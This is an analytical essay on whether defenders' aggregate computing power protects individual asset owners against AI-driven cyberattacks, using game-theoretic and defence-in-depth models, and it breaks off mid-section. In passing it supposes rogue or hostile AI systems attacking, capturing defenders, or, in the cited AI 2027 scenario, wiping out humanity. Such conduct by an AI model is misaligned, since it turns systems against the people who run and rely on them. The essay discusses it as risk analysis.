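# The fragmentation of defensive compute among independent owners

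## The claim that defenders have more computing power, and the reply

The fragmentation of defensive compute is a problem in the theory of AI and cybersecurity. It concerns a world where AI systems carry out cyberattacks with little human help. In that world, the computing power ("compute") behind a system largely determines how much work it can do, including how many copies run, how long each one reasons, and how much code they read in an hour. Some people are reassured by the belief that most of the world's compute belongs to companies, governments and individuals who would want such an attack to fail. According to the fragmentation argument, this total is the wrong measure, because an attack hits only some owners, and those who aren't under attack usually can't do much to help those who are.

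*Aggregate compute* is all the computing power that an attacker's opponents hold, whatever they now use it for. *Effective defensive compute* is the part they can use in time to defend the system under attack. The optimistic claim is about aggregate compute, but the outcome of an attack depends on effective defensive compute.

### The optimistic claim

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made an early version of the claim half in jest in a February 2016 post, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in full in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun wrote that if someone built a malevolent artificial general intelligence, a machine competent across the whole range of human tasks, other people could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. The narrow system would put all its resources into that goal, while the general one would have to spend part of its resources on taking over the world.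 LeCun added the condition "assuming they both have access to the same computational resources". Muehlhauser took the proposal as a joke and answered only the rest of the post.

LeCun's argument does not require defenders to have more compute than attackers. It relies on specialisation, so equal compute is enough. If defenders had ten times as much, the same reasoning would support a stronger conclusion. But the equal-compute condition also implies a contest between one attacker and one defender, each drawing on a single pool. According to the fragmentation argument, that picture is wrong because defensive compute is divided among independent owners.

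Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has made the majority claim outright. In 2024, as TIME reported, he wrote that governments and institutions with more compute would be able to check bad actors with less, so long as everyone had similar generations of models. He returned to the point in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that he published, according to Reuters, in August 2026 alongside a new model that anyone can download and run. There he compares defenders to police forces and armies, which have more weapons than criminals do, and argues that with AI "the defenders will also have more compute" and so get more intelligence out of the same models. This is probably the claim at its strongest. It doesn't require the defenders to own a better model or a cleverer strategy. If both sides run the same system, the side with more chips runs more copies of it for longer. (Zuckerberg adds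 that defenders will sometimes have the better model too.)

Zuckerberg makes a different optimistic argument in the same essay. He grants that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but says that if everyone had such a system, they would use it to harden everything. This argument relies on the systems being widely distributed, and hardly at all on defenders' total computing power.

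Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has argued for this second kind of optimism in more detail. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others that has one ending in which an AI with its own goals wipes out humanity. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts Buterin's essay with comments. Buterin objects that the scenario lets the leading AI's powers grow without limit while everybody else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if both sides have the new tools, cybersecurity will end up favouring defence, because developers will run bug-finding agents on their code before releasing it and leave little for attackers to find. His evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he got from an AI research tool, and progress in sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in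 it can't spread. This evidence is thin, and Buterin concedes that he is more optimistic than most experts. He also concedes that in the short term an attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug finder would find many bugs.

Buterin doesn't compare how much computing power each side has. He thinks defence fails in worlds where one actor gets far ahead and nobody else keeps up, so he wants the technology to spread. He also wants local authorities rather than a central power to run physical security, because a hostile AI could capture a central defender and use it against the people it protects. He therefore sees division among owners as partly a protection, which is a serious objection to treating fragmentation as purely a loss.

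Replies to the essay questioned its practicality. Kokotajlo agreed that it is better to armour the sheep than to hunt the wolves, in Buterin's phrase, but pointed out that societies deal with murder by pursuing murderers, since nobody can put the whole population in body armour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, asked why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead, nobody had already built one to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. The majority claim conflates being able to build a defence with having built one, and his example shows the difference, though it doesn't involve hacking.

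*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) contains the fullest inventory of such arguments, with nine proposed advantages for defence and nine for offence, but no conclusion about which side wins. One of the nine for defence is that defenders outnumber attackers, since nearly everyone has something to defend and few people attack. According to Lohn, this helps mainly because defenders share what they learn. When one defender discovers a flaw or a technique, others soon benefit, often automatically, through updates to antivirus software and detection rules. Attackers contribute involuntarily, since states spy on them and the security software on their own machines picks up new methods. Defenders also make up a large market, which funds innovation.

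Defenders share this advantage through information and products, which are easy to copy, rather than by lending one another machines. Two more of the listed advantages apply within an owner's own network. Defenders can observe it, and they can install as much local computing power as they can afford. An intruder has to run a small model on the victim's machines or send data out to a bigger one, and either may reveal the intrusion. In Lohn's example, the defender can scan a gigabyte of software at leisure, while the intruder risks detection by scanning it or sending it out. This advantage ends at the edge of the network, since an attacker can use distant machines to search open-source code for flaws without touching the victim's systems.

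### What an intrusion involves

An *asset owner* is an organisation or person with legal and technical control of a system that someone could attack. An intrusion against an asset owner usually goes through several stages. The attackers study the target and gather tools and accounts. They get a first foothold, perhaps through a stolen password or a flaw in internet-facing software. They plant something that survives a restart, gain administrator permissions, and move from machine to machine until they reach what they want, which they then copy, encrypt or destroy. As Lohn points out, many stages depend on earlier ones and some recur, so one slow stage delays the whole campaign. That delay has given defenders time to respond. If AI cuts a campaign from months to days, outside help must also arrive within days.

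The defender's work comes in five kinds:

- Finding flaws means searching code for mistakes that an attacker could use.
- Patching means writing the repair and then installing it on every machine that runs the faulty version.
- Configuring means deciding which machines may talk to which, and who may do what on them.
- Monitoring means reading *telemetry*, the logs and sensor records that show what is happening inside a system.
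- Responding means locking accounts, cutting machines off the network and restoring them from backups.

*Defensive compute* is the computing power that owners actually use to find, fix, detect or stop attacks. This deliberately wide definition includes the engineers who remove flaws before anyone uses the software. The security blog *Root Cause* objects that AI policy discussions often leave these engineers out by reserving the word "defenders" for people who monitor deployed systems and respond to incidents. Their work matters a great deal here because they can do it without access to the systems it protects. A company that fixes its program once helps all its customers, but installing the fix on a hospital's server takes access to that server. The *transferable share* is the fraction of one owner's defensive compute that can protect another owner. It will be high for fixing the program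 and low for installing the fix.

### The argument in premises

With these terms the fragmentation argument goes as follows.

1. Most of the world's compute belongs to parties who would oppose a given attacker.
2. An attack falls on particular asset owners, whom the attacker chooses.
3. In the time the attack takes, other owners can do little to lend the victim capacity, share what they see or act inside its systems.
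4. So the effective defensive compute at the point of attack is much smaller than aggregate compute.
5. So the ratio of aggregate compute to the attacker's compute overstates how well defended the victim is.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Lohn's list of nine offensive advantages includes the attacker's ability to choose whom to strike. The argument concedes the first premise to the optimist, although critics have attacked it too. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist whom TIME quoted in reply to Zuckerberg, said that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio considers the idea that good AIs would beat bad ones because there are more good people, and doubts that an owner's goodwill guarantees the conduct of the owner's AI. This doubt matters because a rogue AI running in a respectable company's data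 centre would be using compute that the tally credits to the defenders.

Bengio has another objection, which is closer to the problem of fragmentation. A minority of rogue AIs could strike first with the form of attack that most favours the attacker, and the majority might not find a countermeasure in time. Bengio's main example is a bioweapon, but the argument also applies to computer networks. It would hold even if the majority were perfectly united, so it is a separate reason to doubt that the larger side would win.

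The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which combines three obstacles: limited computing capacity, lack of access to the victim's telemetry, and lack of permission to act on the results. Capacity is the smallest obstacle, because an organisation with money can rent more chips from a cloud company, but the extra chips do little good without the telemetry and the permission. Several institutions exist to get around these obstacles. Owners share *indicators of compromise*, traces of an attack such as a file fingerprint or a network address that others can search for. Many do so through an *ISAC* (information sharing and analysis centre), in which organisations in one sector exchange threat information. Others hire a *managed security provider*, a firm that monitors and defends many clients' systems under contract. Many owners also keep their systems with a *hyperscaler*, one of the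 few companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If such arrangements brought the transferable share close to one, the third premise would be false and the argument would fail.

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that attackers win, because the outcome also depends on the *exchange ratio*, the number of units of defensive compute needed to offset one unit of attacking compute. LeCun's joke amounts to a claim that this ratio is below one. If he were right by a wide margin, an owner with modest compute could hold out alone, without relying on the majority. If the ratio is well above one, attackers can outmatch every individual owner even when the defenders' total is large. It follows only that nobody can infer an owner's safety from that total.

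### Who owns the compute, and what it is doing

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, though peak speed is a rough guide to useful work. The estimates come from company disclosures and analysts' reports, and cover specialised AI chips from five makers but not ordinary servers.

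The fragmentation argument still applies when chips are held by only five owners, because for the most part those owners don't own the systems that attackers target. A water utility, for example, controls its own pumps and passwords but has almost no AI hardware. Compute has become more concentrated, while control over the systems that need defending remains dispersed. The division that matters to the victim is between those who own the compute and those who control these systems. Zuckerberg's essay doesn't address this division. Tech Policy Press complained in its reply that he proposes to distribute superintelligence widely without discussing who owns the machines that produce it.

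The companies that use compute also don't always own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents in use at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, about 1 million at Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The total is about 6 million, but the estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its users. These labs together probably use less than half of all AI compute, since Epoch AI judges that most of it goes to others.

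Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* sorts the hyperscalers' use of computing power into three broad categories, which it can't rank: renting chips to customers, running in-house AI labs, and powering products such as advertising and recommendation systems. Security isn't a category. Some defensive work presumably goes on within all three, but the estimates give no separate figure for defensive compute.

Most compute is busy with other work, so only some of it goes to defence, and only some of that is usable at the point of attack. In an emergency, owners could move more compute to defence if they were willing to interrupt customers and give up revenue, but that wouldn't make it usable wherever an attack occurred. A company that switched every chip it owned to defence would still lack the logs and permission it needed to defend another company.

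### Who receives the defensive tools

Defenders' resources are also uneven, which averages hide. Lohn notes that small and medium-sized organisations make up much of critical infrastructure and can't afford large or highly skilled security teams. Many of them are *trailing-edge organisations*, with old software, few security staff and slow patching. In 2026, some people worried about these organisations used the term "dual-use gap" for the widening distance between the good that a more capable model does for defenders and the harm it does through attackers. The good and the harm don't cancel out for every organisation. Suppose AI makes attackers and defenders each ten times as productive. A bank with the new tools may be no worse off than before, but a school that never receives them faces the faster attackers with its old defences.

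Optimists reply that the tools can be widely distributed. According to Meta's essay, giving people cybersecurity capabilities will secure the long tail of neglected systems. Lohn thinks that if expert-level AI became widely available, every organisation could harden itself about as well as the best-defended large companies do now, and that small organisations might even become harder targets than large ones because they expose less to attack. Yet Zuckerberg also proposes that frontier AI companies commit "significant technical resources" to helping the government harden critical infrastructure, which suggests he doesn't expect access alone to be enough in the near term. A town council that receives an excellent model for free still needs chips to run it on, logs for it to read, and an employee with the authority to take the payroll server offline.

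Wide distribution is still the better reply to the fragmentation argument, because if each owner could defend itself with its own resources, it wouldn't matter that the others can't help. But an optimist who gives this reply can no longer rely on defenders having most of the computing power. The claim is now that even the weakest owners an attacker would bother to target each have enough, and the share of the world's chips that defenders own is no evidence either way.

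## How a large total can leave each owner outmatched

Comparing the defenders' total compute with the attacker's makes sense only if the owners' separate efforts add up to a single defence. Economists have studied when efforts add up this way for public goods, which benefit everyone no matter who pays for them. They traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules, and under either one a large total can still leave protection poor.

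### Three ways to combine effort

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems and explains them with city walls. Under *total effort*, the city has one wall, whose strength depends on the sum of all the builders' efforts. Under *weakest link*, the wall varies in height, and the city's safety depends on the lowest point, and so on the smallest effort. Under *best shot*, there are several walls, and safety depends only on the highest one, built with the largest effort.

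Suppose 999 owners each contribute one unit of effort and one more owner contributes nothing. If defence depends on total effort, the sum is 999 and the idle owner hardly matters. If it depends on the weakest link, the minimum is zero, so that owner leaves everybody defenceless. If it depends on the best shot, the maximum is one, so 998 of the 999 units add nothing.

Computer security has examples of each. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, notes that a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, while the quality of testing can depend on everyone's combined work. It concludes that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers. For best shot, *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives the example of a document that a censor wants to suppress but that stays available as long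 as one computer holding a copy survives.

Grossklags and colleagues add a fourth case, *weakest target*, in which the attacker breaks into only the owners with the least protection. This describes an attack by a criminal who wants machines to send spam from and doesn't care whose they are. One owner's neglect harms only that owner, rather than everyone as it does under weakest link.

Varian shows that when defence costs some owners more than others, adding owners makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. A larger group is more likely to include an owner with low defence costs, which is enough under total effort. It is also more likely to include an owner with very high costs, who sets the level of effort for everyone under weakest link. If the owners are identical and decide independently, their number makes no difference in Varian's model, so the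 trouble with having many owners comes from the differences between them.

Zuckerberg's comparison adds up the defenders' compute and so assumes total effort. This is reasonable for some work, such as when a thousand companies all test the same open-source library, because their efforts do add up. But the defence against a break-in at one company consists of that company's own effort plus whatever the others can bring to it in time.

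### A thousand owners and one attacker

A made-up example shows how much depends on that second part. A thousand owners each have 1 unit of defensive compute, and an attacker has 10. I.e., the defenders have 1,000 units between them, and the aggregate favours them by 100 to 1. But the attacker can direct all 10 units at one owner, who has 1, and there the odds are 10 to 1 in the attacker's favour. (The numbers are an illustration and describe no real group of owners. They also flatter the defenders, since all of their compute already goes to defence.)

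The 100-to-1 figure would describe the actual contest if the attacker spread its compute evenly, so that each owner faced a hundredth of a unit, or if all the other owners could send everything they had to the victim. An attacker who only needs to succeed against one owner has no reason to spread its compute evenly, so the ratio the victim faces depends on how much the other owners can send.

Let f be the transferable share of each other owner's compute. Local defence is then

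1 + 999f

and it equals the attacker's 10 units when f = 9/999, or about 0.9%. This is encouraging for the optimist. The others don't have to put most of their compute at the victim's disposal, or even a tenth of it. If they can transfer one part in a hundred, the victim is no longer outmatched. For the fragmentation argument to succeed on these numbers, transfer has to be almost impossible.

The required share rises quickly under less generous assumptions. At an exchange ratio of 10, the victim needs 100 units, so f must be about 9.9%. At a ratio of 100, f must be 100% just for the victim to draw level. At a ratio of 0.1, the victim is already level and f can be zero.

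Helpers also have to know whom to help. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that they identify the target in time. Expected local defence is then 1 + 99.9f, and parity in expectation requires f of about 9%. But this expected value is misleading, because at 9% the victim has about 91 units one time in ten and a single unit the other nine times. If an attack succeeds whenever the attacker has more compute on the spot, the victim still loses nine times in ten, however large f is. Even partial knowledge of who is under attack can therefore help more than extra compute. If the helpers could narrow the target to ten candidates, they could divide the same 9% among them and bring each to about 10 units, so the real victim would match the attacker every time.

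The last variation keeps the total at 1,000 units but makes the owners unequal. Ten of them hold 90% of the total, or 90 units each, and the other 990 share the remaining 100 units, or about 0.1 each. An attacker with 10 units is outmatched 9 to 1 by a large owner but outmatches a small one 99 to 1. If the attacker picks a victim at random, it will hit a small owner 99 times in 100, and if it picks deliberately, it will always hit a small owner.

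| Assumptions | Victim's own compute | Compute needed for parity | Transferable share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal owners, exchange ratio 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.9% |
| Equal owners, exchange ratio 10 | 1 | 100 | 9.9% |
| Equal owners, 10% chance of identifying the target | 1 | 10 | 9.0% (in expectation) |
| Exchange ratio 10 and 10% chance of identifying the target | 1 | 100 | 99% (in expectation) |
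| Ten owners hold 90%, small owner attacked | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0% |

Neither handicap is extreme on its own, but they multiply, and together they require almost all the compute the other owners have. Concentration makes the victim's starting position much worse but hardly changes the share needed. It may even make help easier to arrange. The ten large owners could together cover the shortfall with 1.1% of their compute, and any one of them could cover it with 11% of its own. A small owner therefore needs an agreement with only one other owner, whereas the equal-owners case requires contributions from 999.

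This arithmetic doesn't settle how much defensive work can really move between owners.

### What a shared reserve saves

Owners who can share compute can rescue each other in an emergency and also keep much smaller reserves. Suppose each of the thousand owners has an independent 1% chance each month of suffering an attack that takes 100 units to repel. Without sharing, each owner has to keep 100 units ready. Together they need 100,000 units, nearly all of which sit idle in a typical month.

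A shared pool only has to cover the owners who have emergencies in the same month. On average there are ten, who together need 1,000 units. A pool of exactly that size would fall short about four months in ten, because the number of emergencies varies. The standard deviation is only about three, however, and the chance of more than twenty emergencies in the same month is below 0.2%, so a pool of about 2,000 units is almost always enough. With a pool that size, each owner contributes 2 units instead of 100.

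The saving from pooling grows with the number of members. A pool of ten owners needs 200 units, or 20 each, for the same level of assurance, while a pool of ten thousand needs about 1.3 each, close to the average need of 1. Insurance works by the same mathematics, which here gives a second measure of the loss from fragmentation. Defenders who can't share must either hold fifty times the reserve or go without, and most will presumably go without.

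The calculation depends on the emergencies being independent. Suppose instead that all thousand owners run the same program, and that each month there is a 1% chance that somebody finds a flaw in it and attacks them all at once. Each owner still has a 1% chance of needing 100 units, and the group's average monthly need is still 1,000. But the group now needs nothing in most months and 100,000 units in a month with an attack. The 2,000-unit pool would then give each owner only 2 of the 100 units it needs. An adequate pool would have to be as large as all the separate reserves combined.

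Anderson and Moore explain that attacks often exploit a weakness in a system that many firms use, which makes worms and viruses unattractive to insure because many firms suffer losses at once. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics Knowledge Guide*, attributes this correlated risk to the dominance of a few platforms, and gives the example of a surge in ransomware against organisations that all ran the same vulnerable Windows file-sharing protocol. Moore suggests that such attacks might have been less pervasive if the organisations had used more varied software.

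Bohme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, argue that classes of cyber risk differ in how correlated they are. An employee who sells a password to a criminal endangers one firm, and a pool can handle many separate cases like that. AI could make emergencies less correlated if it writes a new attack for each victim, or more correlated if it finds flaws in widely used software. Even in the second case, the reserve calculation covers only the work each victim needs separately, which excludes writing the fix for the common flaw.

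### Layers of defence instead of totals

The discussion so far compares one quantity of compute with another. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) takes a different approach, and it gives the best argument I know that an outmatched owner can still defend itself.

 An intruder usually has to get past several obstacles, such as a password, a firewall, restricted permissions and software that flags odd behaviour. The attack succeeds only if one attempt gets past all of them. The probability of at least one breach is

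L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Here p is the probability that a single defence fails against an attempt or is irrelevant to it, n is the number of defences, and N is the number of attempts. If the defences fail independently, one attempt beats all of them with probability p^n. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p^n, and all N fail with probability (1 − p^n)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

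When a breach is unlikely, the formula simplifies to N ≈ L/p^n. For a given level of risk, the number of attempts an owner can withstand therefore grows exponentially with the number of layers. Lohn illustrates this with defences that fail 43% of the time, which is the calculated rate at which ten layers hold five attackers to a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, not a measured one. At p = 0.43, each extra layer multiplies the tolerable number of attempts by about 2.3, so three more layers more than offset a tenfold increase in attempts, and a little over eight offset a thousandfold increase.

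In this model, if attempts are proportional to compute, an attacker with ten times as much compute makes ten times as many attempts, and the victim needs three more layers rather than ten times as much of everything. Being able to concentrate on one owner also becomes much less valuable to the attacker. Suppose the attacker can make a million attempts. If it directs them all at one owner instead of spreading them evenly over a thousand, that owner faces a million attempts rather than a thousand, but needs only about eight extra layers to be as safe as before. The exchange ratio is therefore not fixed, and it improves for the defender as the contest grows if each layer requires about the same resources.

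Lohn also models defences that are certain to fail eventually but slow the intruder down, giving the owner time to notice. The chance that an intruder passes all n layers unnoticed is e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate at which the defender detects intruders and τ is the time it takes to get past one layer. If detection is as fast as the attack, so that λτ is 1, about 20 layers are enough against millions of attempts and, by the same formula, about 35 are enough against a trillion. If both sides speed up equally, each attempt's chance of success stays the same, but faster attackers can make more attempts.

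Relative speed matters much more. When λτ is 1, an owner with 21 layers facing a million attempts has a less than 0.1% chance of being breached. If the attacker becomes twice as fast and the defender doesn't, λτ falls to one half, a breach is practically certain, and the owner would need 42 layers to return to the original risk. Lohn doubts that AI will speed up every step of an attack, because scans are already automatic, phishing attackers must wait for people to respond, and files move no faster than the network allows. Defenders can also slow attacks deliberately, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions. But an owner that lacks the compute to run fast detection could be in serious trouble.

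### When the layers are not independent

The formula multiplies the layers' failure probabilities together, which is valid only if one layer's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. Ten security products that trust the same login system don't meet this condition, because one stolen administrator password may defeat them all.

*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), an earlier paper that derived the same equation, shows how to relax the assumption that layers fail independently. It multiplies the chance of failure by a dependence factor, k, for every layer after the first, so p^n becomes k^(n−1) × p^n. With k at 1.2, a layer fails about 52% of the time once the previous ones have failed, instead of 43%. For an owner with ten layers facing a thousand attempts, this raises the chance of a breach from 19% to 67%. With k at 1.5, the chance is above 99.9%. In the extreme case, where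 all ten layers share one weakness, they protect no better than a single layer.

The 2019 paper also found that similarity between attackers helps the defender more than similarity between defences hurts. If a hundred attackers all use the same technique, a defence that stops one will probably stop the rest. Worms and botnets behave like this today, so their attempts on a given target typically all fail or all succeed. Lohn wrote the 2026 paper to see what happens when AI removes this advantage by making each attempt different. Its results therefore rest on assumptions that are pessimistic for the defender about attackers but optimistic about defences.

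Layers protect an owner less well against attackers that learn. The calculation so far assumes that each attempt must beat every layer in one go. If an attacker who gets past a layer can get past it again whenever it likes, the expected number of attempts is n(1 − p)/p. This grows in proportion to n rather than exponentially, so layers alone are no longer enough to protect the owner. With ten layers and p at 0.43, such an attacker needs about 13 attempts on average, compared with more than 4,600 if each attempt had to start afresh.

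Detection can restore the defender's advantage. If the defender has some chance of noticing each attempt, and then repairs everything the attacker has broken, the attacker must get through the whole sequence of defences undetected. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face an owner with 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, and the owner detects 5% of attempts. The chance of even one breach is below 5%. Doubling any one of the number of defences, their strength or the detection rate reduces it to about one in a hundred million. The example assumes that the owner can tell from logs what the attacker broke and fixes all of it, which requires telemetry and someone to act on it. It doesn't count the benefit to defenders when a repair prompted by one attacker also stops others.

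The paper doesn't fit any of these numbers to records of real intrusions, and Lohn presents the models as simplifications meant to build intuition. They show that an outnumbered defender doesn't necessarily lose, but not that any particular owner has 15 independent defences or could run that many without making its systems very unpleasant to use.

### Which owners have the layers

Lohn's equation describes one target, but it can also show what happens when owners are unequally protected. If two owners each have 10 layers and each face a thousand attempts, with p at 0.43, each has about a 19% chance of being breached, and the chance that at least one is breached is about 35%. If one owner has 16 of the 20 layers and the other has 4, the first owner's risk falls to about 0.14%. The second owner's risk rises to near certainty, and the attacker needs only about 20 attempts to have an even chance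 of breaching that owner.

An average of ten layers per owner therefore describes two very different situations. The owner with 16 gains a little over 19 percentage points of safety from its extra six layers, while the owner with 4 loses about 81 from lacking them. Unevenness among a single owner's layers, by contrast, improves safety. Lohn points out that for a given average failure rate, a set of defences is weakest when all are equally strong. One perfect defence and one useless one stop every attack, whereas two that each fail half the time let a quarter through. But a perfect defence protects an owner only if the attacker has to get past it, so one that belongs to a neighbour doesn't help.

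The same effect is sharper in the learning model. In the example with 100,000 attackers, an owner with 15 defences has less than a 5% chance of a breach, while an owner with 10 defences of the same quality has a chance above 99%. Most people would say both owners have defence in depth, and the difference between them would be easy to miss in a survey of security spending.

Compute affects several terms in these models. More of it lets an attacker make more attempts or move faster. It can also help a defender strengthen each layer and detect intruders sooner, since, as Lohn notes, AI that investigates false alarms would let defenders make their alarms more sensitive. But changing the compute balance alone has limits, as the uneven pair of owners shows. Cutting the attacker's attempts from a thousand to a hundred still leaves the four-layer owner with a 97% chance of a breach. Moving six layers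 from the stronger owner to the weaker one would give them equal layers and lower the pair's risk to 35%. Reaching 35% without moving any layers would require limiting the attacker to about 12 attempts, roughly an eightyfold cut.

The weaker owner could also improve the layers it has. To be as safe with four layers as its neighbour would be with ten, it would need each layer to fail about 12% of the time instead of 43%. Extra compute might help if the owner can use it on its own systems. Some systems will be hard to protect this way with any amount of compute, because an attacker can reach them directly. Lohn's example is an exposed web service, which may have little more than a web firewall and a check on user input.

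## Why independent owners defend too little or in the wrong place

The calculations so far took each owner's defences as fixed, but owners decide how much to spend on security, and most count only their own losses. A company that keeps intruders out stops them from using its systems to reach its customers and suppliers, so owners who ignore this benefit to others will spend too little. But visibly strong defences may also send an attacker who just wants a victim to somebody else, and owners who ignore that harm will spend too much. Both errors occur in economic models of divided defence, so fragmentation doesn't always mean too little defence.

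### Two owners waiting for each other

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models the risk that passes between partners. In its first example, an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The paper applies the same reasoning to computer networks, where a hacker who gets into one machine can often reach the rest.

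Suppose two owners have connected systems, and an intrusion costs its victim 100. An unprotected owner has a 0.2 chance of a direct intrusion. Protection costs 18 and removes that risk completely, but it does nothing about an intruder who arrives through the other owner's systems. If the other owner is unprotected, this happens with probability 0.15. (The numbers are illustrative.) An owner's expected cost then depends on both decisions:

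| | Partner protects | Partner doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| Owner protects | 18 | 33 |
| Owner doesn't protect | 20 | 32 |

The 32 is the sum of 20 for a direct intrusion and 0.8 × 15 = 12 for one through the partner, because in the model, each owner can suffer at most one loss.

If both owners protect, neither wants to stop, because stopping alone would raise its cost from 18 to 20. If neither protects, neither wants to start, because starting alone would raise its cost from 32 to 33. Both situations are *Nash equilibria*, in which no owner can gain by changing only its own choice. The owners can therefore stay at a cost of 32 each, even though each would have a cost of 18 if both protected.

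Protection is worth less to an owner whose partner is unprotected, because some of the losses it prevents would have happened anyway. It saves 20 if the partner is protected but only 20 × 0.85 = 17 if not, which is less than it costs. A small change can therefore lead both owners to protect. If one commits to protection, the other will want to follow, and if the price drops below 17, each will protect whatever the other does. If the price is above 20, one owner's commitment no longer gives the other a reason to protect. At a price of 25, both would still be better off if both protected, but each would do better to let the other pay, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

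The more owners share a network, the harder it is to escape the outcome in which none protects. If ten owners share a network and none protects, one that protects alone still has a 77% chance of a loss through the other nine, so protection is worth buying only below a price of 4.6. Kunreuther and Heal show that this threshold falls to zero as the network grows. (For ten airlines the threshold would be 17.2, since a bomb can explode only once.) Universal protection remains stable, but more owners have to act together to reach it. At a price of 10, five of the ten must protect before the other five will follow, and at 18, nine must protect before the last one will. In a later paper with the same main title, *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther found that the smallest group able to tip everyone else into protecting is also the cheapest.

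This trap depends on two assumptions that may not hold for computers. One is that a second intrusion does no further damage. That's reasonable for a plane, but with computers, one intruder might steal a company's customer records and another might encrypt its servers. If losses added up, protection would be worth 20 to each owner whatever the other did, and both would buy it.

The other assumption is that protection does nothing against an intruder arriving through a partner. *Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) relaxes this assumption and mentions cybersecurity as a case where security spending plausibly reduces transferred risk too. In the two-owner example, the bad equilibrium disappears if protection stops just one in fifteen of those intruders. With ten owners, it has to stop about one in six. The bad equilibrium therefore exists in the model but is rather fragile,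 and I expect it to matter most where partners have trusted connections that bypass each other's defences.

AI could strengthen or weaken an owner's incentive to protect. If attackers become better at direct intrusions and that risk doubles to 0.4, an owner gains from protecting alone at any price below 34, up from 17. If they instead become better at moving between connected systems and the risk of spread rises from 0.15 to 0.2, that limit falls from 17 to 16.

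### Sending the attacker next door

Kunreuther and Heal also consider a burglar choosing among identical houses. With ten houses, each has a 10% chance of being the target. If one puts up a sign for an alarm that always works, its risk falls to zero and the risk to each of the others rises to 11.1%. An alarm that the burglar can't see lowers the neighbours' risk, because it makes the whole street riskier to rob. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ayres and Levitt on LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. In high-crime areas, an extra unit's benefit to society was as much as 15 times its cost, but the buyers received less than a tenth of the benefit.

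Whether an owner's security helps or harms neighbouring owners depends partly on whether attackers can see it. An attacker can often tell from outside that a server has the latest patch, but usually can't tell how closely anyone reads its logs.

In the simplest model in *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015), each owner has one target and chooses the probability of protecting it. The attacker observes these probabilities and strikes the target least likely to be protected, breaking ties at random. An owner whose target is struck while unprotected loses v, and full protection costs c.

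If all the owners protect with the same probability, say 60%, any one of them can escape the attack by going to 61%. The others then have the same reason to go to 62%, and this continues until everyone protects with certainty. When v is at least c, this is the only equilibrium.

Protecting every target separately can be very wasteful, because the attacker strikes only once. If a successful attack causes a loss of 100 and protecting a target costs 18, ten owners spend 180 to prevent a single loss of 100. Someone planning for all ten would leave every target unprotected and accept the loss. The *price of anarchy* measures this waste. It is defined here as the total cost in the worst equilibrium when owners choose separately, divided by the lowest total cost a single planner could achieve. A value of 1 means that choosing separately adds no cost. In this example, the value is 1.8 for ten owners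 and 180 for a thousand. For five or fewer it is 1, because a planner would also protect every target.

In general, the price of anarchy for n owners is nc/v once nc exceeds v, so it grows without bound as owners are added. It is also unbounded if each owner has k targets, but the race to full protection then ends in equilibrium only if v is at least kc. If v is less than kc, an owner would rather drop all its protection and accept one loss, and no equilibrium exists. In the closest approximation to one, owners protect each target with probability v/kc, and the price of anarchy is n + 1 − v/kc.

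Lou and colleagues then generalise the model and find that the price of anarchy is bounded unless a target that escapes attack has a payoff of exactly zero to its owner. Suppose instead that each target costs 10 to run. For a thousand owners, the total is then 28,000 when they choose separately and 10,100 under a planner. The ratio is about 2.8, which is also its limit as owners are added. Without running costs the ratio was 180, but the waste is 17,900 in both versions. The ratio is smaller only because both totals now include running costs, so a bounded price of anarchy can still leave a lot of waste.

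### Why a few owners can do worse than many

The targets in those models are independent. Lou and colleagues simulate networks of 64 targets in which a failure can spread from one target to its neighbours, so defending one target again helps protect others. They vary the number of owners from one to 64, using software to keep closely linked targets under the same owner where possible. To approximate an equilibrium, they let each owner in turn choose its best response to the others, and repeat this from many random starting points.

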